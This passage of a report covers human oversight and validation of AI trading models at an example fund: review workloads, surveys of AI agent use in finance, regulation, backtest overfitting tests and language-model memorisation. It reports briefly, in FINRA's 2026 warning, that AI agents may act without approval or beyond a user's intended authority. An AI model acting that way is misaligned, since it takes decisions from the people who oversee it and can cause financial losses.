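| Placing any other order | $17,000 if the share falls 30% | Hours | Autonomous action within limits | Portfolio manager |

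The small orders could wait for approval, but the fund leaves them to the model because the possible losses are small and the manager is as likely to harm a routine trade as to improve it. The fund supervises execution more closely, even though each lot is tiny, because a faulty algorithm could repeat a small loss thousands of times before anyone read an end-of-day report.

Every decision also needs one named owner who answers for it and has the power to stop it, though the owner need not do each review themselves. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators advise banks to name the people responsible at each stage of a model's life and to watch for conflicts of interest, such as those between the staff who build a model and the staff who test it. They also want a model's critics to have enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to get changes made. For these reasons,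 the table has the chief investment officer release the refitted model instead of the developer. A fund with eight employees may have nobody suitable to test the model and can pay an outside specialist to do it, but one of its own staff still has to own the decision.

An owner can be formally accountable for a decision but unable to intervene. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC's examiners may consider whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to do so. A manager who sees only a share's name and a quantity lacks the information, and a trader who must phone the founder before cancelling an order lacks the authority. If the only person who can stop the system is asleep in New York when the London market opens, nobody has the practical ability, so the fund needs a deputy for each owner.

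### How many orders one person can review

Reviewing the example fund's 400 weekly orders at two minutes each would take 13 hours and 20 minutes, or a third of a working week. But the orders come in batches. If the model produces the day's 80 orders overnight and the manager has an hour before the market opens, she can spend only 45 seconds on each one.

Reviewing the 40 largest or most unusual orders takes 80 minutes a week. If the manager spent the full 13 hours on these orders instead, she would have 20 minutes for each, enough to read recent news about the company and find the lawsuit that the model has no input for.

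The protection she loses by not reviewing the other orders depends on which orders contain mistakes. Suppose four orders a week contain a mistake that a careful reviewer would recognise, such as one caused by a misrecorded share split. Suppose also that a selected order is five times as likely as any other to contain such a mistake, because faulty data tend to produce large or strange orders.

| | 40 selected orders | 360 other orders |
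|---|---|---|
| Total value | $20 million | $20 million |
| Faulty orders in an average week | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Value of the faulty orders | $714,000 | $143,000 |

The manager then sees 36% of the faulty orders, but those account for 83% of the money at stake in faulty orders. Even if mistakes were no more common among the selected orders than among the rest, the faulty orders she sees would account for half of that money. These figures optimistically assume that she recognises every mistake she sees.

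They also treat mistakes as independent, and selecting single orders works badly when mistakes are linked. If one corrupted data feed distorts 100 small orders worth $5.6 million in total, none of them may look unusual. The optimiser might also build a $3 million position through a series of orders that are each too small to select. The fund can deal with both problems by ranking totals as well as single orders. The manager would see the week's combined purchases in each company and industry, and the combined value of all orders that depend on the same input.

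It also helps to check ten of the remaining orders at random each week, which takes 20 minutes. If a fault affects a tenth of the small orders, a sample of ten has about a 65% chance of including at least one faulty order, and four weekly samples have a chance of more than 98%. Random checks are much worse at finding rare mistakes. If 2.6 of 360 orders were faulty, a weekly sample would include one only about 7% of the time.

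The manager's workload can rise sharply when a market regime ends. Suppose the fund sends her every order whose inputs fall outside the normal range, and the number rises from 40 a week to 200. Reviewing them takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, in a week when she also has to call worried clients. If the fund always sends exactly 40, her workload stays the same, but 160 unusual orders go through without her review.

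The fund therefore has to decide in advance what happens to an order that nobody reviews in time. Cancelling is usually the safer default for a purchase. Cancelling a sale that would reduce risk could make matters worse, so the fund might let such sales proceed up to a fixed size. It could also make the system place fewer and smaller orders whenever the queue is longer than the manager can handle.

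### What financial firms do now

The main source on current practice in Britain is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published on 26 October. AI agents turn out to be common in British finance, though few have much freedom. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the detailed results from the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire:

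| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Any agent in use | 80% |
| Agents that support decisions | 80% |
| Agents that carry out actions within set rules | 46% |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |

A firm could report several kinds. No more than 9% of firms expected to have agents executing trades, including those planning it for the coming year. Here, 2% is about two firms and 9% is about nine.

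The 9% figure is at best a rough guide to what investment firms intend. Banks and insurers also took part, and firms that rarely trade have little reason to plan a trading agent, so the share among active traders could be higher. The answers are self-reported, and the regulators present them as evidence about the participants only. The figure also counts a small insurer the same as a large bank. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), ten respondents accounted for 62% of all the AI systems that firms rated as highly important.

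The question about trades also covered only agents. A fund that sends a refitted model's forecasts straight to an execution algorithm is trading automatically, but it may not regard either program as an agent. So the survey doesn't show that people approve most trades in Britain.

More worryingly, Lewis Silkin reports that while 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding to oversee AI they had built themselves, only 24% did so for AI from outside suppliers. Most relied instead on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Controls were also stronger before a system went live than afterwards, and DIGIT reports that only about half of firms carried out ongoing monitoring. A person has little basis for rejecting a system's output if she does not understand the system and nobody tracks its performance.

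A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, appears to contradict the British one. It found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The results may differ largely because the surveys define autonomy differently. An agent that acts within set rules, which 46% of the British firms had, has some autonomy but would not count as broadly autonomous.

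Investors' accounts suggest that they use AI more to inform decisions than to carry them out. Barclays surveyed 410 institutional investors about credit markets in May 2026. As 張 reports in *AI搶飯碗？*, 44% of hedge funds used AI for research and about a quarter used it to select securities, but 77% gave it only a limited role in trading and execution, as did 84% of traditional asset managers. Analysts and portfolio managers who spoke to S&P Global, a ratings and data company, gave similar accounts. Its *AI Enters the Investment Workflow* reports that even regular users check AI output against established data and make the investment decisions themselves.

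Some of the largest firms ban AI from deciding trades by itself. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report of 13 November, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater. The ban presumably covers newer AI systems such as agents, because large trading firms have used automated algorithms for many years.

Retail brokers have gone much further than these institutions. Robinhood lets its customers decide whether to approve their agents' trades. Its earlier agent accounts seem to have averaged about 200 trades a day, and a customer who spent two minutes reviewing each one would need nearly seven hours a day. Most of the public may be more cautious. Three-quarters of British adults would give AI some financial tasks, but few would let it trade their investments, according to a poll reported in *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial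 tasks* (Ingham, 2026). Robinhood's agent users chose the service, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what most investors want.

### What the rules require

The US guidance on model risk, an April 2026 letter known as SR 26-2, does not cover generative or agentic AI. It replaced SR 11-7, according to the Federal Reserve. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from the new guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

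In April the regulators also promised to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned, and it does not seem to have appeared since. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three regulators, has issued its own request, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* shows it is about examinations of banks' technology.

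The OCC's November framework partly fills the gap. It covers generative and agentic AI, including in market activities, and calls AI "Super Intelligence" because an executive order requires the term. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists human approval for consequential decisions among the controls banks should consider. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) adds limits on permitted use and kill switches for agents that act incorrectly.

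None of this is enforceable, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Banks may still find the framework hard to ignore. Examiners were already asking about kill switches and human oversight in June, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October they were also asking how banks approve agents' actions and whether people remain involved in key decisions, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

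British regulators rely on existing law, which gives them more power over individuals. Under the senior managers regime, named executives answer personally to the regulator for their part of the business. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's data chief, confirmed that the regime will apply to AI agents. The foreword to *The Mills Review*, an FCA report on AI in finance, acknowledges that firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, but says there is no need to rush into new rules.

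On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice from its tests with firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises the findings on governance: before a system goes live, firms should know who is accountable, match controls to risk and provide human oversight. The FCA also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to serious AI failures and near misses. It does not specify which trades a person must approve.

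At meetings recorded in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), some British banks and insurers questioned whether keeping a human in the loop to approve individual actions can work for agents. Several suggested putting more effort into testing, monitoring and limiting what the whole system does. The review arithmetic above supports this approach for small, frequent actions, but it is no reason to stop having a person approve the few decisions that could do serious damage.

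Hong Kong comes closest to requiring human review of investment content. In November 2024 its Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) issued a circular to the firms it licenses on their use of generative language models. The circular treats investment advice, recommendations and research for clients as high-risk uses, and requires a person to check the output for factual accuracy before the client receives it. It mainly addresses false statements to clients, so it is less clear how far the requirement applies to a manager who uses a language model only to choose a fund's positions.

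The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed broader guidelines in November 2025. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. That rating would determine the amount of human oversight. Unlike the US guidance, the proposal includes generative AI and agents.

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval or go beyond the authority a user meant to give them. It also warned that their decisions can be hard to trace because they involve many steps. FINRA suggested that brokers consider where to put a person in the loop and how to restrict and record what agents do. The report creates no new obligations, but brokers' existing duties to supervise their business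 apply whether or not they use AI.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Those people must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it adequately. However, the Act lists only two high-risk uses specific to finance: judging the creditworthiness of individuals, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Trading is not on the list, so Article 14 does not normally apply to investment models.

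If the example fund is an American fund run by an independent adviser, almost none of these documents applies to it directly:

| Document | Whom it addresses | Effect on the example fund |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | US banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | None, though it can borrow the methods |
| OCC framework | Examiners of national banks, federal savings associations and federal branches of foreign banks | None |
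| UK senior managers regime | Firms with UK authorisation | Binding on a British manager the fund hired |
| SFC circular | Firms with a Hong Kong licence | Relevant only if it used such a firm |
| MAS proposal | Financial institutions in Singapore | None |
| FINRA report | US brokers | Indirect, through the broker that handles its orders |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk systems, with related duties for users | None for trading |

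Separate rules on market access and algorithmic trading require brokers and some trading firms to control automated orders. The fund's adviser also owes its clients duties of care and loyalty under the US Investment Advisers Act, whether a person or a program chooses the shares. Those duties give the adviser a reason to record who may approve what, but the adviser decides how to separate the 40 orders from the other 360.

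## Testing a model's past record for luck and leaked information

When the example fund's chief investment officer decides whether to release a new model version, the main evidence is usually a backtest. A weak model can still have a strong backtest if the developers tried many versions and kept the luckiest, or if the simulation used information that nobody had at the time. An independent validator has to check for both problems before the release.

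### Walk-forward testing

The simplest precaution is to hold out part of the data, fit the model on the rest and test it on the held-out part. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives several reasons to distrust a single hold-out. Experienced developers remember how markets behaved in the held-out years and may design the model to suit them, even unintentionally. A short hold-out proves little, and the paper cites a recommendation to avoid the method with fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years of data for a strategy that trades weekly. Holding out the latest years also deprives the model of the data that most resemble the present.

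Walk-forward testing uses a series of short hold-outs instead. Suppose the example fund has data from 2016 to 2025:

1. Fit the model on data from 2016 to 2020.
2. Simulate its trades in January 2021, including trading costs.
3. Move the training period forward by one month, refit the model and simulate February.
4. Continue to December 2025 and join the 60 monthly results into one record.

This closely imitates the fund's monthly refitting. A firm can also decide in advance what counts as passing. Trading Strategy's *Backtesting & Research Methodology* summarises a framework called AlgoXpert, in which a strategy must pass in most of the test windows and a catastrophic result can disqualify it. The strategy then goes through a final test with all its settings locked. Testers also look for a range of settings that all work reasonably well, because a single setting that far outperforms its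 neighbours is probably a fluke.

However, walk-forward testing produces only one record, from one sequence of events. It also stops being a fair test if the developers run it with, say, 100 different settings and keep the best, because they have then used the test data to choose the model.

### Purging and embargo

The example fund's model predicts returns over the following month, so each training example covers a month. One dated 15 December 2020 pairs a retailer's profit surprise with its return up to 15 January 2021. If the test period starts on 1 January, the training data already contain two weeks of the returns that the model is supposed to predict, which the fund could not have known on 31 December.

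Purging removes every training example whose outcome period overlaps the test period. Here it removes roughly the last 21 trading days before the test.

An embargo removes training examples from a short period after the test period. It matters in cross-validation, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set and the model may train on later data. If the test period is January 2021, a training example from early February might include a share's volatility over the previous month, which depends on January prices and so carries information about the test period. The length of the embargo should depend on how far back the inputs reach. One month is too short if an input averages prices over a year.

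Neither method corrects data with the wrong dates. A company may publish its December accounts in February and revise them in May, but a database may store only the revised figures under December. A backtest that uses those figures for a January trade relies on information that wasn't published until May. Testing only on companies that exist today causes a similar problem, because it leaves out those that went bankrupt.

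### Combinatorial purged cross-validation

Combinatorial purged cross-validation, which the investment researcher Marcos López de Prado introduced in 2018, produces many simulated records from the same data. The example fund could divide its ten years into ten one-year blocks and proceed as follows:

1. Choose two blocks for testing and use the other eight for training.
2. Purge the training data and apply an embargo after each test block.
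3. Fit the model and record its simulated returns in the two test blocks.
4. Repeat for all 45 possible pairs of test blocks.
5. Each year has now served as a test block nine times, so join the results into nine complete ten-year records.

A single Sharpe ratio of 0.8 hides the variation visible in nine ratios that range from 0.2 to 1.4. The number of records depends on how the data is split. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024), which builds portfolios with a type of neural network, tested on eight of ten blocks each time and obtained 36 records from 45 splits. Its results ignored trading costs, an omission that cross-validation would not reveal.

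The nine records are not independent, because they all come from the same ten years. In most splits, the model also trains on years that come after the test period. For example, a model trained on 2022 and tested on 2021 uses data from a year when stocks and bonds fell together, which the real fund would not have had in 2021.

*Backtest Overfitting in the Machine Learning Era* (Arian, Norouzi Mobarekeh and Seco, 2024) compared several testing methods on artificial markets with sudden jumps, changing volatility and switches between regimes. The combinatorial method was the best at avoiding overfitted strategies, and walk-forward testing did notably badly. Purging made little difference to ordinary cross-validation. Artificial data let researchers control which patterns are real, but they may make the combinatorial method look better than it is. Training on later data does little harm if the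 simulated regimes recur, but a real market can enter a regime with no precedent in the data. A validator should therefore ask for a walk-forward test to estimate what the fund would have earned and a combinatorial test to see how much the result depends on particular years.

### How good a result luck can produce

Overfitting means fitting a model to accidents in past data that will not recur. One way to overfit is to try many variants and keep the best. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate how good the best is likely to look when none of the variants has any skill. For *N* independent variants and *y* years of data, the expected highest annual Sharpe ratio is approximately

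[(1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))] / √y.

Z(*p*) is the value below which a share *p* of the area under a standard bell curve lies, γ is a constant of about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. With 100 variants, the two Z values are 2.33 and 2.68, and the expression in square brackets is 2.53. Dividing by the square root of 5, the number of years, gives 1.13.

The example fund claims a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 for its model. If its developers tested 100 worthless, independent variants on five years of data, they should expect the best one to exceed that ratio. The chance that at least one would reach 1.0 is about 72%, compared with 1.3% for a single worthless variant.

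| Independent variants tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 5 years | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 10 years | Years of data needed to bring it down to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 1.03 | 10.6 |

More data help, but slowly. Doubling the record from five years to ten doesn't make up for an increase from 45 variants to 1,000.

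The calculation assumes that the variants are independent, which is rarely true. If the developers changed one setting slightly each time, 100 variants might be equivalent to only ten independent ones, with an expected best Sharpe ratio of 0.70. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent variants with principal component analysis, which finds how many separate sources of variation their returns contain.

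An ordinary significance test doesn't account for this search. A Sharpe ratio of 1.0 over five years has a t-statistic of about 2.24, above the usual threshold of 2. *Backtesting and Validation*, a course chapter, cites Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), who found this threshold too lenient given how many return patterns researchers have published. They proposed a threshold of 3, which would require a Sharpe ratio of 1.34 over five years.

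### The probability of backtest overfitting

The luck calculation needs only the number of variants. If the developers have also kept the returns of each one, the validator can check whether choosing the best variant in one part of the data leads to good results in another. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey and colleagues describe a procedure for doing this:

1. Make a table of returns with one column for each of the *N* variants and one row for each day.
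2. Divide the rows into 16 blocks of equal length.
3. Choose eight blocks for selection and keep the other eight for testing. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each way, find the variant with the highest Sharpe ratio in the selection blocks. Rank it against the other variants in the test blocks, from 1 for the worst to *N* for the best.
5. Divide this rank by *N* + 1 to get the relative rank ω, and calculate λ = ln[ω / (1 − ω)].
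6. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of the 12,870 results in which λ is below zero, which means that the chosen variant fell in the bottom half.

If the variant that performs best of 100 in the selection blocks ranks 30th from the bottom in the test blocks, ω is 0.30 and λ is −0.86. Because λ is negative, this split counts towards the PBO. The validator needs only the returns, so the procedure works even if the developers will not share the model's code.

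Bailey and colleagues illustrate the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) with two series of 1,000 artificial daily prices. The first was a random walk with no pattern. They searched 8,800 combinations of settings for a monthly trading rule, and the best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. An ordinary test put the chance that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero at less than 1%, but the PBO was 55%. They then added a real monthly pattern to the second series. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, not much higher than before, but the PBO was only 13%.

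They suggest rejecting a model if its PBO exceeds 5%, following the usual practice in significance testing. Their own simulations suggest that this rule is very strict. They mixed one good strategy with 99 worthless ones over 1,000 days:

| Sharpe ratio of the good strategy | PBO over 1,000 days | PBO over 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70–80% | 40–50% |
| 2 | 10–20% | 0–4% |

Even a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 2 would fail after 1,000 days. The simulations exaggerate the problem somewhat. Bailey and colleagues set each worthless strategy's Sharpe ratio to exactly zero over the whole period, so one that did well in half of the data had to do badly in the other half. Still, the example fund's model could fail the 5% rule even if its true Sharpe ratio is 1.0. A high PBO is a good reason to distrust how the developers chose the model, but it doesn't prove that the model is worthless.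 If all the variants are similarly good, their ranking is mostly chance and the PBO will also be high.

Bailey and colleagues checked the accuracy of their procedure by comparing its estimates with a direct calculation for artificial strategies. The average difference was 2.1 percentage points and the largest was 9.9 points, when the procedure gave 24.7% instead of 14.8%. Its errors were almost always overestimates, which is the cautious direction. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) argues that the test sets overlap heavily, because the same blocks appear in many of them. The 12,870 results therefore amount to far fewer independent tests, and a PBO from one real data set is less precise than that number suggests.

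Developers can also distort the PBO. Leaving out failed variants makes it too low, and adding variants that never had a chance of working makes the chosen one look better by comparison. If developers used the PBO to choose a model, trying variants until one scored well, they would cause the overfitting that it is supposed to detect.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The deflated Sharpe ratio compares a backtest's Sharpe ratio with the one that luck would produce. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced it to correct for the number of trials and for returns that do not follow a bell curve. The formula is

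DSR = Φ[(S − S₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g × S + (k − 1) / 4 × S²)].

*S* is the observed Sharpe ratio per period, such as a month, and *T* is the number of periods. The skewness *g* is negative when returns include occasional large losses. The kurtosis *k* measures how common extreme returns are and equals 3 for a bell curve. Φ converts the result into a probability. The luck benchmark, *S₀*, is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all trials, multiplied by the expression in square brackets in the luck formula.

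For the example fund, a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.0 is 0.289 a month, and five years give 60 monthly returns. If the developers tried 100 independent variants, and the variants' Sharpe ratios varied as much as those of worthless variants would, the benchmark *S₀* is 0.129 × 2.53, or 0.327. If returns follow a bell curve, the deflated Sharpe ratio is then 0.39. It would be 0.74 with ten trials and about 0.985 with one trial, for which the benchmark is zero. To reach 0.95 after 100 trials, the backtest would need a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.9.

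A deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.39 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equalled the luck benchmark would do no better than the model did in 39% of samples. It doesn't mean that the model has a 39% chance of working. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this kind of confusion among five common mistakes, along with neglecting how often a test would detect a good strategy.

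Even if each firm tests only one idea, most of the ideas that pass can be worthless. Suppose that 1,000 firms each test one idea on five years of data, and that 50 of the ideas have a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 while the rest are worthless. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would pass about 36 of the good ideas and 48 of the worthless ones.

The formula also assumes that returns are independent from one period to the next, but volatile periods tend to cluster. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives the uncertainty of a Sharpe ratio under those conditions. A validator could use this result in place of the simpler formula.

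All these calculations depend on an accurate count of trials. If the developers ran 100 trials but report ten, the fund will calculate 0.74 instead of 0.39. The fund should therefore record the settings, data version and daily returns of every trial, including abandoned ones. Software should do this automatically each time someone runs a backtest, because people forget failures and have reasons not to report them. The count should also carry over from month to month, because a team that compares ten settings at each monthly refit runs 120 trials a year.

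### Why published patterns weaken

The fund's log cannot include trials that other people ran. If a developer takes an idea from an academic paper, the researchers may have tried dozens of others first, and rival funds can read the same paper.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 characteristics that published studies had linked to stock returns. Compared with returns in the original studies' samples, average returns from these patterns were 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A pattern that earned 10% a year in the original study would on average have earned 7.4% and then 4.2%.

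The first decline is an upper limit on the effect of luck and overfitting, because some investors may have learned of the pattern before publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the research. Returns fell less in shares that are risky or expensive to trade, which fits that explanation. But Jacobs and Müller's *Anomalies Across the Globe* (2020) studied 241 patterns in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States.

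The size of the correction depends on whether the backtest covers years before or after the pattern was published. Suppose the example fund adopts a pattern that researchers published at the end of 2025 and tests it on the previous five years. If the pattern then weakens by 58% and volatility stays the same, the Sharpe ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.42 and the expected yearly gain falls from $20 million to $8.4 million. But researchers have known since the 1960s that share prices continue to drift after profit surprises, so any decline in that pattern should already appear in the fund's data, and subtracting another 58% would count it twice.

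### What language models remember

A language model can leak information even when the fund has purged its own data, because the model's training text may describe what happened after the simulated trade. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu tested this in *The Memorization Problem* (2025) with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data end in October 2023. They asked it for the value of a named economic indicator on a given date.

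| Figure | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 percentage points | 0.26 percentage points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 percentage points | 0.95 percentage points |
| Monthly change in US jobs | 0.00% (last ten years before the cutoff) | 97.4% |

The model could also give the exact level of the S&P 500 on some dates. It recalled individual share prices too, especially those of well-known companies in recent years.

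Telling the model to ignore later information did not help. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed it to use nothing after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of quarters afterwards. For quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time, although there were only about five of these.

Removing names and dates is a common alternative, but the model can often work them out. The researchers took opening statements from company earnings calls and removed the names, numbers, places and dates. GPT-4o identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, which are among the most discussed companies in the world, and gave the right quarter and year for 93.2% of Apple's calls. It also recognised a 2018 call by Ethan Allen, a much smaller company that makes furniture, from a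 text about shipping delays and a large order.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that no test on the years before a model's training cutoff can separate skill from memory. A correct forecast could come from either, and a wrong one doesn't settle the question because the model might be imitating forecasts people made at the time. Training a model to forget has the same problem, because an outsider cannot tell whether the information is gone or just no longer appears in the model's answers.

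Other researchers are more optimistic. *Large Language Models* (2024) argues that economists can manage leaked information through their choice of model and research design. It focuses on whether the texts in a study were also in the model's training data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues respond that excluding those texts from the training data is not enough. A model that was not trained on a 2007 article about house prices may still judge the article pessimistic because it learned about the 2008 crisis from other texts.

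This makes some tasks much riskier to backtest than others. The example fund can probably backtest a language model that copies reported revenue from old accounts, since the right answer doesn't depend on later events, but it cannot safely backtest one that rates the tone of an old earnings call or lists a company's main risks.

One solution is to train models only on text from before a given date. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv, Manela and Wu (2025) built a series of such models and used them to predict next-day share returns from news. They found that the resulting portfolios had Sharpe ratios similar to those from a much larger Llama model without this restriction, and concluded that the leak in this task was modest. This is compatible with the findings on GPT-4o, because thousands of articles repeat the official GDP figures but few describe how a small company's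 shares moved the day after a particular headline. However, the restriction leaves less text to learn from, and a fund cannot use this method to test a commercial model it plans to trade with.

Testers can also estimate how large the leak is. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) estimates how likely it is that the training data contained each text and checks whether the model's forecasts are better for the texts with higher estimates. If they are, part of the model's apparent skill is probably memory. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) examines the limits of using such estimates to detect and filter out contaminated trading signals. Because of these limits, a clean result should not count as proof that nothing leaked.

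The most reliable solution is to test the model only on events after its training cutoff. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) goes further by asking language models to estimate economic figures before their official release. An investment firm can do the same by storing each forecast with its date.

However, these records are short. With a 5% false-positive rate, a fund needs about six years of returns for an 80% chance of detecting a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0, and about eight months for a ratio of 3.0. A year of later data would therefore be a serious test of the simulated Sharpe ratio of 4.1 that Didisheim and colleagues obtained with Llama 3. The example fund's more modest claim would take so long to confirm that the fund would probably replace the language model first.

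### What a validator should demand

The validator should first ask for a written explanation, dated before the backtest, of why the model should make money, because it is easy to invent one once the results are in. Alpha Architect's *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (2018) introduces a research protocol by Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz that begins with this requirement.

The validator then needs enough material to repeat the work:

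| Evidence | How the validator uses it |
|---|---|
| The automatic log of all trials, with daily returns | Calculates the PBO and the deflated Sharpe ratio independently |
| Original data with publication dates | Rebuilds a sample of trades using only what was public at the time |
| Code for the walk-forward and combinatorial tests | Checks the purging, the embargo and the trading costs |
| Publication date of any borrowed pattern | Reports results before and after that date separately |
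| Exact version and training cutoff of any language model | Reports results after the cutoff as the main evidence |

The validator should check the log against computing records. If the records show 300 backtests and the log lists 40, the validator should use the higher number until the developers can explain the difference. A language model must be a fixed version, because a supplier may update the model without changing the product name, which would move its training cutoff. The validator should also turn off web search during the backtest, or the model could look up what happened.

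Two experiments can reveal leaks that a code review missed. In the first, the validator delays every simulated trade by one day. The example fund expects its gains to arrive evenly over 21 trading days, so the delay should remove about a twenty-first of them. If the Sharpe ratio drops from 1.0 to 0.3, the model probably depends on information from the day of the trade, or on a price the fund could not have traded at. In the second, the validator randomly reassigns the returns among the shares on each date, in both the training and the test data, and reruns the whole process many times. The average Sharpe ratio before costs should then be close to zero. If it is clearly positive, the simulation itself is creating profits.

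Finally, the developers should hand over a locked version of the model, which the validator runs unchanged on new data. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk for presenting a strategy at a conference and promising to publish its results on the following six months of data. Six months of returns provide little evidence of whether a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is 1.0, but the strategy can't have been fitted to them in advance.

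## Testing a model on market conditions it was not trained on

A backtest can mislead even when it is free of luck and leaked information, because its average return depends on how often each kind of market occurred in the test years. Suppose the example fund's model gains 1.2% a month above cash in calm markets and loses 0.65% a month in stressed ones. If 20% of months are stressed, the average monthly gain is 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.83%, or about 10% a year, as the developers claim. If 50% are stressed, the average falls to 0.275% a month, or 3.3% a year.

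| Share of stressed months | Expected return a year above cash | On $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2% | $24.4 million |
| 20% | 10.0% | $19.9 million |
| 50% | 3.3% | $6.6 million |
| 100% | −7.8% | −$15.6 million |

The fund breaks even when about 65% of months are stressed. To draw up such a table, a validator needs to know how the model performs in each kind of market when it has not been trained on that kind. Out-of-regime validation measures this by leaving some market conditions out of the training data and testing the model on them.

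### Holding out a whole regime

Cross-validation by calendar year may cut a regime in two. A model tested on 2022 could have trained on early 2023, when US stocks and bonds were still moving together. A stricter procedure removes the whole regime:

1. Write down the rule that defines the regimes, the dates it gives and the result that counts as a pass. Store all three before anyone runs the model.
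2. Remove every month of one regime from the training data, with purging and an embargo at its edges.
3. Refit the model on the remaining data and choose its settings again.
4. Simulate trading in the removed months, using the trading costs of that time.
5. Restore those months, remove the next regime and repeat.
6. Report the result for every regime, with the worst beside the average.

Suppose the fund's rule finds two stressed periods in its ten years of data, and the test gives these invented results:

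| Months held out | Number of months | Average monthly return above cash |
|---|---|---|
| February to November 2020 | 10 | −1.0% |
| January 2022 to February 2023 | 14 | −0.4% |
| Both stressed periods | 24 | −0.65% |
| Calm months | 96 | 1.2% |
| All months | 120 | 0.83% |

The fund would lose about $20 million if the worst regime returned and again lasted ten months. A reviewer who saw only the average of 0.83% would miss this risk and probably approve the model.

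The fund also has to choose whether to remove the two stressed periods one at a time or together. If it removes only 2020, the model can still learn from 2022 how shares behave when investors are frightened. Removing both is a harder test and closer to a first crisis, because the model trains only on calm months. The fund cannot remove all the calm months at once, because the remaining 24 months would be too few to train on. It has to hold out the calm months one stretch at a time.

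As with any hold-out test, developers who remember the months removed from the training data may have designed the model to suit those months, so the result probably overstates the model's performance slightly.

*Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading* (2026) uses a related design for a model that trades shares. The researchers validate the model on one regime after another in chronological order, with a training period that grows at each step and a one-day purge at each boundary. They keep 2025 for a final test. This order keeps later data out of training but leaves the earliest regime untested. They also compare the training data with 2025 using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, and find a meaningful shift. A firm can use the same test to check whether its final test year differs from the training years, although a shift in the data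 doesn't prove that the relation between inputs and returns has changed.

### Ways to label regimes

A firm can define regimes by economic dates, by volatility or with a clustering program:

| Method | What counts as a stressed period | When the label is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
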